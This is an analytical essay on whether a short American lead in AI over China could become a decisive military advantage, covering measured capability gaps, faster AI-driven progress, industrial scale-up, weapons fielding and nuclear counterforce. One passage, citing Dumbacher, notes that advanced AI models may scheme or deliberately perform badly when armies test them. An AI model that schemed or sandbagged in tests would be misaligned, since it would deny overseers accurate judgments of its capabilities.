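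Most estimates put the United States' lead at six to eight months, though having 16 times the computing power might suggest a lead of years. ChinaTalk attributes the short lead to how much Chinese companies gain from following closely. It estimates that they are six to seven months behind, about half the 13 to 14 months it would expect if they couldn't follow.

### How large the gap was in 2026

Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, has measured the gap in two ways. Two government testers have also measured it: the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their measurements do not all compare the same things.

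| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and best Chinese models since 2023, general ability | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best closed and best open-weight models since January 2026, general ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, tested April 2026 | The frontier and China's DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
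| AISI, July 2026 | Closed models and two Chinese open-weight models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| 80,000 Hours | Best American and best Chinese models, dozens of tests | 6.5 months |

The four-month figure comes from Edwards and Emberson at Epoch AI. For each day from January to May 2026, they took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test makes the gap look shorter, because a model can be somewhat worse without being significantly worse. When they required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the gap was six months. They also found an average difference of 8 points on the index. Epoch AI reports that the best score has been rising by 14 points a year, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress.

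AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the Chinese models seemed to be catching up.

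But GLM-5.2 matched American models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI and CAISI then tested a newer Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. It beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), by contrast, reported that Kimi K3 practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost. A model can be close to the frontier in everyday work but well behind in hacking, which matters more for a sudden attack.

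These figures may understate the true gap. American companies don't release all of their best models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, which developers can't prepare for. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Some smaller errors make the gap look larger than it is. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, and outside companies that host them sometimes run them badly.

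Other sources describe the gap as almost gone. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the distance between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely". Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) gives the report's figure for March 2026, an American lead of 2.7 percent. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 percent in October. These are differences in test scores, and a gap that is almost closed by that measure can still represent months of work. On Epoch's index, where GPT-5.5 Pro has 159 points, a 2.7 percent lead would be about 4 points, or nearly four months of progress.

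The gap may also widen soon. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

### What a lag of four months is worth

If some measure of AI capability doubles every D months, a follower L months behind has 2^(−L/D) of the leader's capability. The table gives the follower's share for lags of 4, 7 and 14 months. The first two are close to the measured gaps, and the third is ChinaTalk's upper estimate of China's lag if it couldn't follow American work.

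| Lag | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 79% | 50% | 6% |
| 7 months | 67% | 30% | 0.8% |
| 14 months | 45% | 9% | 0.006% |

Both sides can therefore cite the same four-month lag to support their view. A skeptic who expects capability to double once a year would calculate that the follower has about four-fifths of the leader's capability, while a proponent who expects AI research to speed up until capability doubles every month would calculate one-sixteenth.

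The size of the lead depends as much on the measure used as on the speed of progress. METR's time horizon has been doubling about every 89 days, so a follower four months behind could handle tasks only 39 percent as long as the leader's. Epoch's index rises by a steady number of points each year, so the same follower would be about 5 points behind, with 97 percent of the leader's score.

Neither number is a share of military power. An AI that can handle tasks only half as long as its rival's may be useless for a military job that needs the full length. Military contests also tend to have thresholds. A defender whose AI finds 94 percent of the flaws in its networks can still lose the networks to an attacker who finds one of the remaining flaws. But a nuclear-armed state can be far behind in every technology and still deter an attack if a few of its missiles would survive it. Armed forces also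 depend on ships, fuel and trained crews, which no test of an AI model measures.

### Whether a lead would survive faster progress

The table assumes that the lag stays the same while progress speeds up. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, once relied on a similar assumption and then withdrew it.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, considered a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast, with many companies and countries advancing together. Kokotajlo put the chance that one AI project would get far enough ahead to dominate such a world at 30 percent or more, while many people thought that nobody could.

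He started from the claim that, several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If progress became 10 to 100 times as fast, 30 years of it would take roughly four months to three years, so a lead of that length might be enough for conquest. The historical comparison is shaky, because an army sent back 30 years would soon run out of fuel and spare parts that the older economy couldn't supply.

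Kokotajlo also thought a project could keep such a lead. It would use everyone else's public discoveries while hiding its own, so it could stay ahead even if the rest of the world combined discovered more. He expected research to speed up much more than leaks and spying. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

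In early 2021 he explained his mistake in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in discoveries with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has a stock of secrets that would take its rival four months to rediscover. If everyone's research becomes 12 times as fast, the rival needs only ten days. Capability now doubles every month instead of every 12 months, but the lag has shrunk by the same factor, so the rival still has 79 percent of the leader's capability. That share would drop to 6 percent only if the lag remained four months.

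That can happen if each side's acceleration comes from its own work. Kokotajlo compares this case to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks greatly.

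Kokotajlo concluded that his old argument now supported nearly the opposite of his original claim, at least when many projects share in the progress. He still thought that a company doing 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. Paul Christiano, the AI researcher whose picture of the future Kokotajlo had started from, accepted that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. The correction therefore weakens the case for a small project more than the case for a large state.

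The prospect of AI speeding up AI research also makes secrecy central to the dispute. If the acceleration comes mostly from AI systems doing research inside one company's data centres, the leader could produce much of its own progress and keep it private. But rivals will share in the acceleration if companies go on selling each new model within weeks of finishing it.

Even if the leader keeps its lead, that lead may be too short to give it the military advantage Aschenbrenner describes. He forecasts weapons development at ten times the normal pace. At that pace, a four-month lead equals a little over three years of ordinary development, and a seven-month lead equals almost six. A state would need a lead of two to three years to match the 20 to 30 years that he thinks separated the two sides in the Gulf War. With a four-month lead, its weapons research would have to run 60 to 90 times as fast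 as normal to open the same gap.

### Whether a lead could grow

Davidson describes how a country could turn an early lead into dominance without attacking anyone. He expects that once AI and robots can do nearly all work, an economy could invest its output in more of them, and larger economies would grow faster than smaller ones. Most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth that much.

In Davidson's simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose one group of countries has 60 percent of world output, the rest have 40 percent, and the two groups don't trade. If both grew at the same steady rate, their shares would never change. In this model, the larger group has 86 percent of world output by the time its economy has grown tenfold, and 98 percent by the time it has grown a hundredfold. The smaller group follows the same growth path, always the same length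 of time behind.

Trade makes it harder for the leader to stay ahead. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so all other countries would outgrow it if they traded with one another. To outgrow them, it would first need more than half of world output. Davidson thinks AI could raise its share that far. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. Breaking off trade would still be expensive, because no country can make advanced chips alone, but he thinks a leader might accept a temporary loss in return for lasting dominance.

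Davidson finds the objection about copying much more convincing. American AI would be worth most to people who have factories, workers and raw materials, and most of those resources are outside the United States. He imagines American companies competing to sell advice to German manufacturers, who would then build the new robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid sales that make its own country richer. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doesn't know whether any country would make that effort, and he leaves aside whether rivals would use force to stop the leader.

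When Davidson posted *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on LessWrong, one reader replied that leaks would fall sharply once AI had replaced human researchers, because no humans would know the secrets and no human spy could join the staff. The reader thought that even a small country could then outgrow the rest of the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. This answers the worry about spies well, provided the AIs themselves don't leak. It does little about the German robots, because rivals can still buy a company's products and reverse-engineer them.

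### Copying weapons and adopting AI

Weapons may be harder to copy than AI models. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), a study of military imitation by Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, compares two attempts to copy a rival's weapons. Before the First World War, Germany copied Britain's new battleships fairly quickly. China had much more trouble matching the American F-22 stealth fighter, especially its engines, despite extensive spying. Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to complexity. A modern fighter has so many interacting parts that blueprints contain only some of what its makers know, and the rest is in the experience of engineers and their organisations.

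This finding helps the proponents, because a state could lose its lead in AI within months and keep its lead in weapons for years. But complexity would also slow the leader down when it first tried to build the weapons. And the evidence comes from a time when only people did engineering. A follower with AI a few months behind the best might be able to work out much of the missing know-how for itself.

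The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that being first matters so much. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the countries that gained most from technologies used throughout the economy, such as electricity and computers, spread them most widely. In the late nineteenth century, Germany was ahead in new industries such as chemicals. Ding argues that the United States became the leading economy because it spread machine tools and standardised parts through its factories and trained many ordinary engineers to use them. If AI works the same way, a six-month lead in models matters less than how many companies and military units use AI well.

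By Ding's standard, the country that gains from adoption is the one whose companies use the technology, so the popularity of Chinese models does not by itself show that China is winning. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains, reports that Chinese open-weight models drew about 66 percent of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. American developers' models drew 33 percent. But the American economy gains when American companies use Chinese models. El Financiero reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase do so, and that one San Francisco start-up cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by switching to them.

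A lead in invention can help a country's models spread. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks open-weight models, notes that a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in use, because people choose the best model by default. Ding's examples also took decades, so they are good evidence about a long economic contest but provide little evidence about a sudden cyberattack, which a small team with the best model could carry out before anyone else had adopted it.

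The length of lead a state needs may depend on the ability in question. In the discussion of his retraction, Kokotajlo agreed that there was no obvious good overall measure and suggested listing the skills that could be decisive and measuring each separately. One reader distinguished a broad advantage across many abilities from a "tall" one, meaning overwhelming superiority in one important ability. A four-month lead in hacking might be enough to shut down air defences that the other side hasn't had time to repair, but a four-year lead in aircraft design might not help find a submarine.

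### Which readings should move each side

A change in the lag is hard to interpret without knowing the doubling time. If Chinese models remain seven months behind while the doubling time falls from four months to two, the follower's share drops from 30 percent to 9 percent, and skeptics should take the lead more seriously. If the lag also halves, the share stays at 30 percent, and the leader gains no additional advantage from the faster progress.

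American companies could provide a test by keeping their best models private for longer and making distillation harder. If ChinaTalk is right about how much Chinese developers gain from following, the gap should grow from six or seven months towards 13 or 14. That would support the proponents, since a state trying to dominate its rivals would presumably keep its best systems secret. If the gap barely changed, Chinese developers would have shown that they can keep up mostly through their own work, and proponents should expect any lead to be short. The test would have to use tasks that developers haven't seen and include the companies' unreleased models.

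A single theft of a leading model's weights would be strong evidence against a lasting lead, especially if the thief had enough chips to run many copies. Several years of failed attempts by rivals would be evidence for one.

Military exercises could test Ding's argument. If well-trained units with six-month-old models regularly beat units that had just received the newest ones, proponents should worry less about who has the best model. If beginners with the newest models won instead, skeptics could no longer rely on slow adoption to protect the side that is behind.

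## How quickly designs become weapons in the field

A state that stayed ahead in AI would still have to turn its lead into weapons before its rivals caught up. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, points out that AI is an information technology, so it has a military effect only once someone builds it into hardware or infrastructure. A cyberattack may need little new hardware, but a state would need a great deal to surpass its rival's weapons or economy.

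### From idea to trained unit

Suppose an AI designs a cheap missile for shooting down other missiles. Engineers build a prototype, fire it at targets and fix whatever goes wrong. A company then sets up a production line, finds suppliers and checks that the thousandth missile works as well as the first. Soldiers learn to operate the missile, and their commanders decide where to put it and who may fire it. AI could help at every stage, but some of the work at each stage depends on machines, materials or people.

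| Stage | What AI could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Calculations, drawings, software, circuit boards | Measurements that nobody has made yet |
| Prototype | Choice of parts, instructions for machine tools | Making and assembling the parts |
| Testing | Simulations, analysis of results | Firing the weapon and repairing it |
| Factory | Layout, orders, control software | Construction, installing and adjusting machines |
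| Supply chain | Contracts, redesign around scarce parts | Expanding the suppliers' own factories |
| Training | Manuals, simulators | Practice with real equipment |
| Doctrine | War games, draft plans | Agreement among commanders and politicians |

Success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. AgiBot, the Chinese company that makes the most humanoid robots, describes building a prototype, designing it for mass production and setting up supply chains as "entirely separate challenges", according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

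In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale considers software the work AI is most likely to take over, followed by electronics. He is less sure about mechanical design because current models reason badly about physical objects, a weakness he attributes to a lack of training data. He also expects AI to manage projects well, since it is good at writing documentation and might one day pass its memories directly to another AI. But he concedes that even an infinitely capable AI could speed up development only to a point, because people couldn't run experiments fast enough.

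Under Amdahl's law, if a share w of a project's time goes on work that AI can't speed up, AI can make the whole project at most 1/w times as fast. Even if design took no time, a ten-year weapons programme that includes three years of building and testing would still take three years, so AI could make it at most 3.3 times as fast. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a century of military progress in less than a decade requires a speed-up of more than ten times. Physical work would therefore have to make up less than a tenth of today's schedules, or become much faster itself. Physical work could speed up somewhat without robots, because better designers may need fewer prototypes and a rich state can test several at once.

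Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to build the means for a disarming strike. He puts the present American lead at seven months. If the lead stayed at seven months, a rival would spend most of those years with AI as good as the AI that started the project. His argument therefore depends on the lead growing, which he expects to happen once governments treat AI research as a military secret.

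### The industrial explosion

AI would get around much of this limit if it could also do the physical work. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, describes three stages by which this might happen. At first, people would do the manual work under AI direction, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the people, and robot factories would build more robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar think these factories could reproduce about once a year with current physical technology. Eventually, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. This estimate relies partly on comparisons with living things, and nobody has built such machines.

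Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar figure for robot factories in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The entry for aluminium, for example, might list the electricity, ore and machining used to make it. Binder combines these with companion tables of each industry's equipment and buildings to calculate how fast all the industries could expand together if machines did all the work.

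Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. Growth this fast is possible because it compounds. If $100 worth of machines and buildings produces about $70 worth of new ones a year, after replacing those that wear out, and the new ones start work at once, the stock doubles in a year. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Extra factories would also be of little use today without more workers to staff them.

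The estimate assumes 2017 production methods and no new technology, so better machines could make growth even faster. But it describes an economy that is already automated, and AGI would begin with very few robots. Binder expects total output to take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years and then again in another two.

He gives little weight to some objections to an industrial explosion. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers displaced by machines could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. Mining makes up only about 1 percent of output, so scarcer minerals would hardly slow growth. He also thinks slow adoption could delay the explosion but not prevent it, and he calls a few years of delay "a rounding error" because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

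A delay of a few years can be decisive militarily, even if both states suffer it equally. The leader would keep its head start, but its rival would have years to notice what was happening and respond. Binder writes that a two-year head start in a doubling economy means four times the production, which is true once output doubles every year. In the early years, when electricity generation takes four years to double, a two-year head start would give the leader only about 40 percent more electricity. A seven-month head start would give it about 10 percent more.

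### Robots, drones and shells in 2025 and 2026

Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11 percent more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The number in operation has more than doubled in seven years, to 5 million. If the federation's forecast of 806,000 installations in 2029 is right, annual installations will grow by about 8 percent a year, and there will be no industrial explosion this decade.

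China installed 354,000 of these robots and the United States almost 38,500, so the country with the best AI does not have the most automated factories. If robot installations were a fair measure of industrial strength and doubled every year in both countries, the United States would need a head start of more than three years to match China.

Humanoid robots are growing much faster from a tiny base. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, estimate that companies made about 16,000 in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. Counts for the first half of 2026 vary widely:

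- About 19,100 worldwide, from the research firm Smart Analytics Global, in WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026).
- More than 22,000 worldwide, from Counterpoint Research, in The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026).
- More than 40,000 from China alone, from a Chinese industry report, in Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026).

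Part of the trouble is that manufacturers disagree about whether a robot with a human torso on wheels counts.

Few of these robots do factory work. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) gives Counterpoint's breakdown by use: 33.6 percent for entertainment, 27 percent for research and producing training data, 19 percent for guiding people in public places, 12.8 percent for manufacturing, and 4.9 percent for logistics. Smart Analytics Global puts "industrial and commercial" uses at more than 70 percent. Both could be right if "commercial" includes entertainment and guiding, since Counterpoint's figures also add up to about 70 percent without research and data.

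Denain and Rivière also ask how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became good at most manual work. Their historical comparisons include American fighter aircraft in the Second World War, whose annual production growth rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. They then consider how factory construction and component supply might limit robot production. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if funding is unlimited, and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting an existing car plant can take six to ten months. The scarcest components are precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Current world output of reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any.

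If the breakthrough came at the end of 2027, they think humanoid production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They think 100 to 200 million drones a year is achievable, because drones need fewer purpose-built factories. They assume that people run the factories and that robots don't build other robots, so proponents can treat these as low estimates for a world with AGI. But robots can't build the first new factories until there are enough of them, and building a new Western plant would take more than three times as long as the present American lead in AI.

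Wartime Ukraine is the best recent example of fast weapons production. First-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using an onboard camera, appeared at the front in 2023 because artillery shells were running short. Zadorozhnyy reported in *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones* (2025) that the armed forces would receive 3 million in 2025, nearly 2.5 times as many as in 2024. By January 2026, more than 160 Ukrainian companies were making them, according to *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026).

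Deliveries then sped up. By October 2026, the defence ministry had received almost 3.7 times as many drones of all kinds as in the same period of 2025, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026). This figure covers the ministry's purchases, and total production may have grown more slowly. TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial* (2026) gives a forecast of 5 to 6 million air and naval drones for 2026. A Ukrainian serviceman quoted in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) expects 8 to 9 million FPV drones alone.

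The United States had much less success with an older product. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Pentagon planned to raise production of 155 mm artillery shells from 14,000 a month to 100,000 by October 2025. Military Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155-mm ammo production* (2026), citing the Pentagon's inspector general, reports that production was 36,000 a month in March 2026. The Army had spent $469 million on a highly automated plant in Texas that opened in 2024 and had not produced any metal parts that met the contract's specifications. To save time, the contractor had tried to adapt machinery for a 1958 shell to make a newer one. Portal Obronny's *USA wydały miliardy na amunicję. Produkcja 155 mm wciąż daleko od celu* (2026) reports that some of the replacement capacity will probably not be ready until the end of 2028.

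The table puts these figures on the same scale as Binder's estimate.

| Product | Period | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots installed worldwide | 2024 to 2025 | 1.1 |
| American 155 mm shells | 2022 to March 2026 | About 1.3 |
| Binder's automated economy | After the build-out | About 2 |
| FPV drones delivered to Ukraine's forces | 2024 to 2025 | 2.5 |
| Humanoid robots shipped worldwide | First half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | 3.7 |
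| All drones delivered to Ukraine's defence ministry | 2025 to October 2026 | 3.7 |

Output of a single physical product can therefore grow faster than Binder's automated economy, at least for a few years. But FPV drones are simple enough for small workshops to assemble, and production of humanoid robots started from almost nothing. American fighter planes were neither simple nor new, and the United States had to put its whole economy on a war footing to build them that fast. An industrial explosion would need this sort of growth in power stations, mines and machine tools at once.

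### Whether weapons could become ten times cheaper

Pimpale argues that a state might not need robots. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper just by doing the intellectual work, enough for a superpower to afford the sensors and interceptors for a disarming strike. His main evidence is the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace.

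| Type of spending | Share of total | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28–48% | Mostly engineers and analysis, plus propellant, test facilities and hardware |
| Overhead | 21–22% | Finance, legal work, contracts, compliance, business development |
| Cost of revenues | 31–51% | Technicians, production and test engineers, materials, components |

If AI did all the research, development and overhead for free, the product would still cost 31 to 51 percent of what it costs now, so it would be only two to three times cheaper. For a tenfold cut, the cost of revenues would also have to fall, by 68 percent at the company where it is 31 percent of spending and by 80 percent at the company where it is 51 percent. Assuming that the other work is free is generous, because AI cannot make propellant free. If a tenth of the spending on research, development and overhead remained,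 the cost of revenues would have to fall by 90 percent at both companies.

Pimpale expects cheaper components to provide much of this saving. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, while its camera sensor, housing and processor may cost a few thousand. Most of the rest of the price covers research and qualification tests, and the maker has to recover that cost from a small number of sales. If a company spends 40 percent of its budget on cost of revenues, half of it on components, then making the components ten times cheaper and eliminating all research, development and overhead costs would not cut its total costs tenfold. It would also have to cut the other half of its cost of revenues by 60 percent. Some of that half pays engineers whom AI could replace, but some pays the people who weld, assemble and launch the rockets, who would keep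 their jobs in a forecast without better robots.

Pimpale also expects larger savings on defence products, which usually cost more than similar commercial ones because their makers have to produce more paperwork and hire people with security clearances, who are scarce and expensive. A government would have to clear an AI only once. He doesn't say how large the defence mark-up is. If AI removed all of it, along with the research, development and overhead costs, the total cost would fall to a tenth only for products that now cost three to five times as much as their commercial equivalents.

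Combining the two arguments supports a larger saving. If the rocket company's defence products cost twice as much as its commercial ones, removing that difference and making components ten times cheaper would cut the total cost about ninefold. But every step would have to succeed almost completely, including the component tests, some of which require physical work.

Mass production also weakens the claim. Research takes a large share of spending at companies that make few rockets, but a state that wanted tens of thousands of interceptors would spread the design cost over so many that free design would hardly change the price of each one. Large orders would make the interceptors cheaper, but a rival with weaker AI could place large orders too. AI would give its owner a lasting cost advantage mainly if it kept finding designs that were simpler to build. The launch companies' accounts give little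 evidence of how likely that is.

### Decisions, tests and replacements

The Texas shell plant shows that price is not the only obstacle. In Kreps and colleagues, Fearon imagines that AGI has a brilliant idea for improving drone swarms. People would still have to make countless small decisions to build a factory based on the idea, and thousands more before an army could use the drones. They would have conflicting interests and information they didn't share with one another. Fearon thinks no amount of intelligence can remove this obstacle. He cites Arrow's theorem, which says that no voting rule can combine people's rankings of three or more options while meeting a few modest conditions.

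The theorem is weaker support than it seems, because one of those conditions rules out a dictator, and in an army a general can settle a disagreement by giving an order. But giving an order doesn't help the general learn what contractors and junior officers have kept to themselves. And more information might not have saved the Texas plant, since the officials in charge had accepted the risk of using unproven equipment.

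Fearon concludes that the greatest military benefit of AGI may go to the state that uses it to make its arms industry radically more efficient. Proponents of the industrial explosion would agree, but Fearon thinks success would depend more on a country's government and society than on its AI.

Weisiger expects factory output to limit a state even after its new weapons reach the battlefield. In Ukraine, both sides answer new drones with jamming and nets, and the firepower is so heavy that no weapon survives for long. An army that relied on AGI would have to replace its equipment constantly, so it could fight only as hard as its supplies allowed. In a long war, the number of drones an army has at any time is roughly its daily supply multiplied by the number of days a drone lasts. Ukraine's 3 million FPV drones in 2025 came to about 8,200 a day. If each lasted three days before soldiers used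 or lost it, the army would have about 25,000 at once. If a new Russian jammer cut a drone's life to one day, Ukraine would have to triple production to get back to 25,000.

Weisiger's argument is strong against the idea that a state could win a long war with a few wonder weapons, but much weaker against a state that can double its production every year, because that state could replace its losses better than anyone else.

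Armed forces can also be slow to get new equipment they have already chosen. *Production delays snag the US Army's new 120mm tank shell* (Peck, 2026) reports that the contractor for a new American tank round delivered only 1.5 percent of the rounds due between 2021 and 2026. Ukraine approved 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment in the first eight months of 2026, or about six a day, according to UA.News. The contrast suggests that much of the delay comes from rules and incentives, which a frightened government could change, though this evidence is too limited to prove that all peacetime armies are slow.

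How much AGI could safely speed up fielding depends on the weapon. Ukraine's forces can test a new drone in combat within days, and if it fails, they lose one cheap drone. A government can't test a system for tracking every enemy submarine this way, because it would discover a serious mistake only after starting a nuclear war.

Proponents can answer that AI would take over much of the managing and testing too. It could draft contracts and safety documents, plan around shortages and run thousands of simulated tests before anyone built a prototype. It might also have warned the Army that the old machinery in Texas wouldn't work. But Dumbacher notes that armies would have to test the AI itself, and that advanced models may scheme or deliberately perform badly in tests. If people have to check everything an AI tester approves, much of the delay returns. A government that trusted AI enough could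 save more time by letting it approve weapons and place contracts by itself, which would remove many of the human decisions Fearon describes.

### Which readings should move each side

The share of humanoid robots in factories and warehouses, about 18 percent in Counterpoint's figures, would be a better measure than total shipments, because most of the robots still perform, guide visitors or produce training data. Skeptics should take the industrial explosion more seriously if that share rose above half while shipments kept tripling, and especially if robot makers increased production without hiring more people. Growth of 50 percent a year in industrial robot installations would be even stronger evidence. If AI could do most office work and installations still grew by only 8 percent a year, proponents should expect the explosion to start much later than AGI.

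Reducers would give an earlier signal. Under existing plans, Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and at least quadruple by 2030. If demand for robots surged, they think output could grow 10- to 30-fold.

Launch companies' accounts offer a way to test the claim that AI could cut launch costs tenfold without robotics. If AI took over most of the companies' engineering and the cost of revenues per launch hardly changed, a cut that large would look unachievable. If that cost fell by two-thirds, with no more launches than before and no new robots, the claim would be credible.

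The most useful measure of military adoption is the time between the decision to develop a weapon and the day the first trained unit has it. If AI cut design work from years to weeks but complex weapons still took nearly as long to reach units as they do now, that would support Fearon. Skeptics should change their minds if a country at peace repeatedly took new missiles or aircraft from first design to large-scale use in less than two years, particularly if it had to build new factories to do so.

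## Whether hidden nuclear forces could be found and destroyed

Even a state with millions of advanced weapons could not safely attack a nuclear-armed rival that could still fire back. The most direct solution would be to destroy the rival's nuclear weapons before it could launch them, but nuclear-armed states have spent decades making that difficult.

### How nuclear forces survive

States keep long-range nuclear missiles in silos, on mobile launchers and on submarines. Silos are reinforced underground launch tubes. Everyone can locate them, but only a very close hit will destroy one. Mobile launchers, the heavy trucks that carry and fire missiles, are easy to destroy, but an attacker has to find them first. Ballistic missile submarines are also fragile once found, but they can stay hidden in the ocean for months.

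| State | Silos | Mobile launchers | Missile submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | No | Patrol the open Atlantic and Pacific |
| Russia | Yes | Yes | Patrol protected northern and Pacific waters near home |
| China | Yes | Yes | Patrol protected seas near home |
| Britain | No | No | Carry the whole force |
| France | No | No | Carry most of the force, alongside aircraft |

Pimpale lists six things that an attacker must achieve at the same time:

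1. Prevent the victim from launching when its sensors detect the attack.
2. Locate and destroy the submarines.
3. Locate and destroy the mobile launchers.
4. Destroy every silo.
5. Shoot down whatever the victim still manages to fire.
6. Overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

Hidden nuclear forces are harder to find and destroy when the victim is alert. In peacetime, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in known garrisons, and most states have only some of their submarines at sea. Pimpale therefore thinks a surprise attack in peacetime would be the easiest, because the attacker would have to search for only a handful of submarines. But he expects the attacker's preparations to take months and involve several branches of its armed forces. If the victim noticed these preparations, it could send its submarines to sea and its launchers onto the roads.

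### Why the sea hides a submarine

Navies hunt submarines mainly by sound, which can travel for hundreds of kilometres under water. Radar hardly works there because salt water conducts electricity and absorbs radio waves, so a radar pulse fades within centimetres of the surface. Blue and green light gets further than radar, but not as far as sound.

Passive sonar listens for a submarine's machinery and propeller. It doesn't give the listener away, but it shows only the direction of a sound and at best a rough distance. Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, so it can find even a silent submarine. But the submarine can hear the pulse from much further away than the searcher can hear the echo, so it can leave before it is detected.

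Modern submarines are so quiet that a British and a French one, both carrying nuclear missiles, collided in the Atlantic in 2009. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) reports a Chinese naval study of how far away American sonar could detect a Chinese submarine in the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 kilometres wide between Japanese islands. A sonar array towed by a ship would detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 kilometres. A large array on the seabed would detect one at 5 to 63 kilometres, depending on the noise and how the water carried sound that day.

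Other sensors avoid the problem of quiet machinery but have limits of their own:

| Sensor | What it detects | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetometer | The steel hull's effect on the Earth's magnetic field | Range of about 1 km, or 6 km claimed for the newest designs |
| Satellite radar | Traces of the submarine's wake on the surface | Works poorly if the submarine is slow or deep, or if the wind is high |
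| Satellite laser | Light reflected by the hull | Reaches about 200 m down, and cloud or ice blocks it |

A submarine's magnetic signal falls with the cube of distance. Extending the detection range from 6 kilometres to 60 would therefore require a sensor a thousand times as sensitive, which would also pick up a thousand times as many faint disturbances from other sources.

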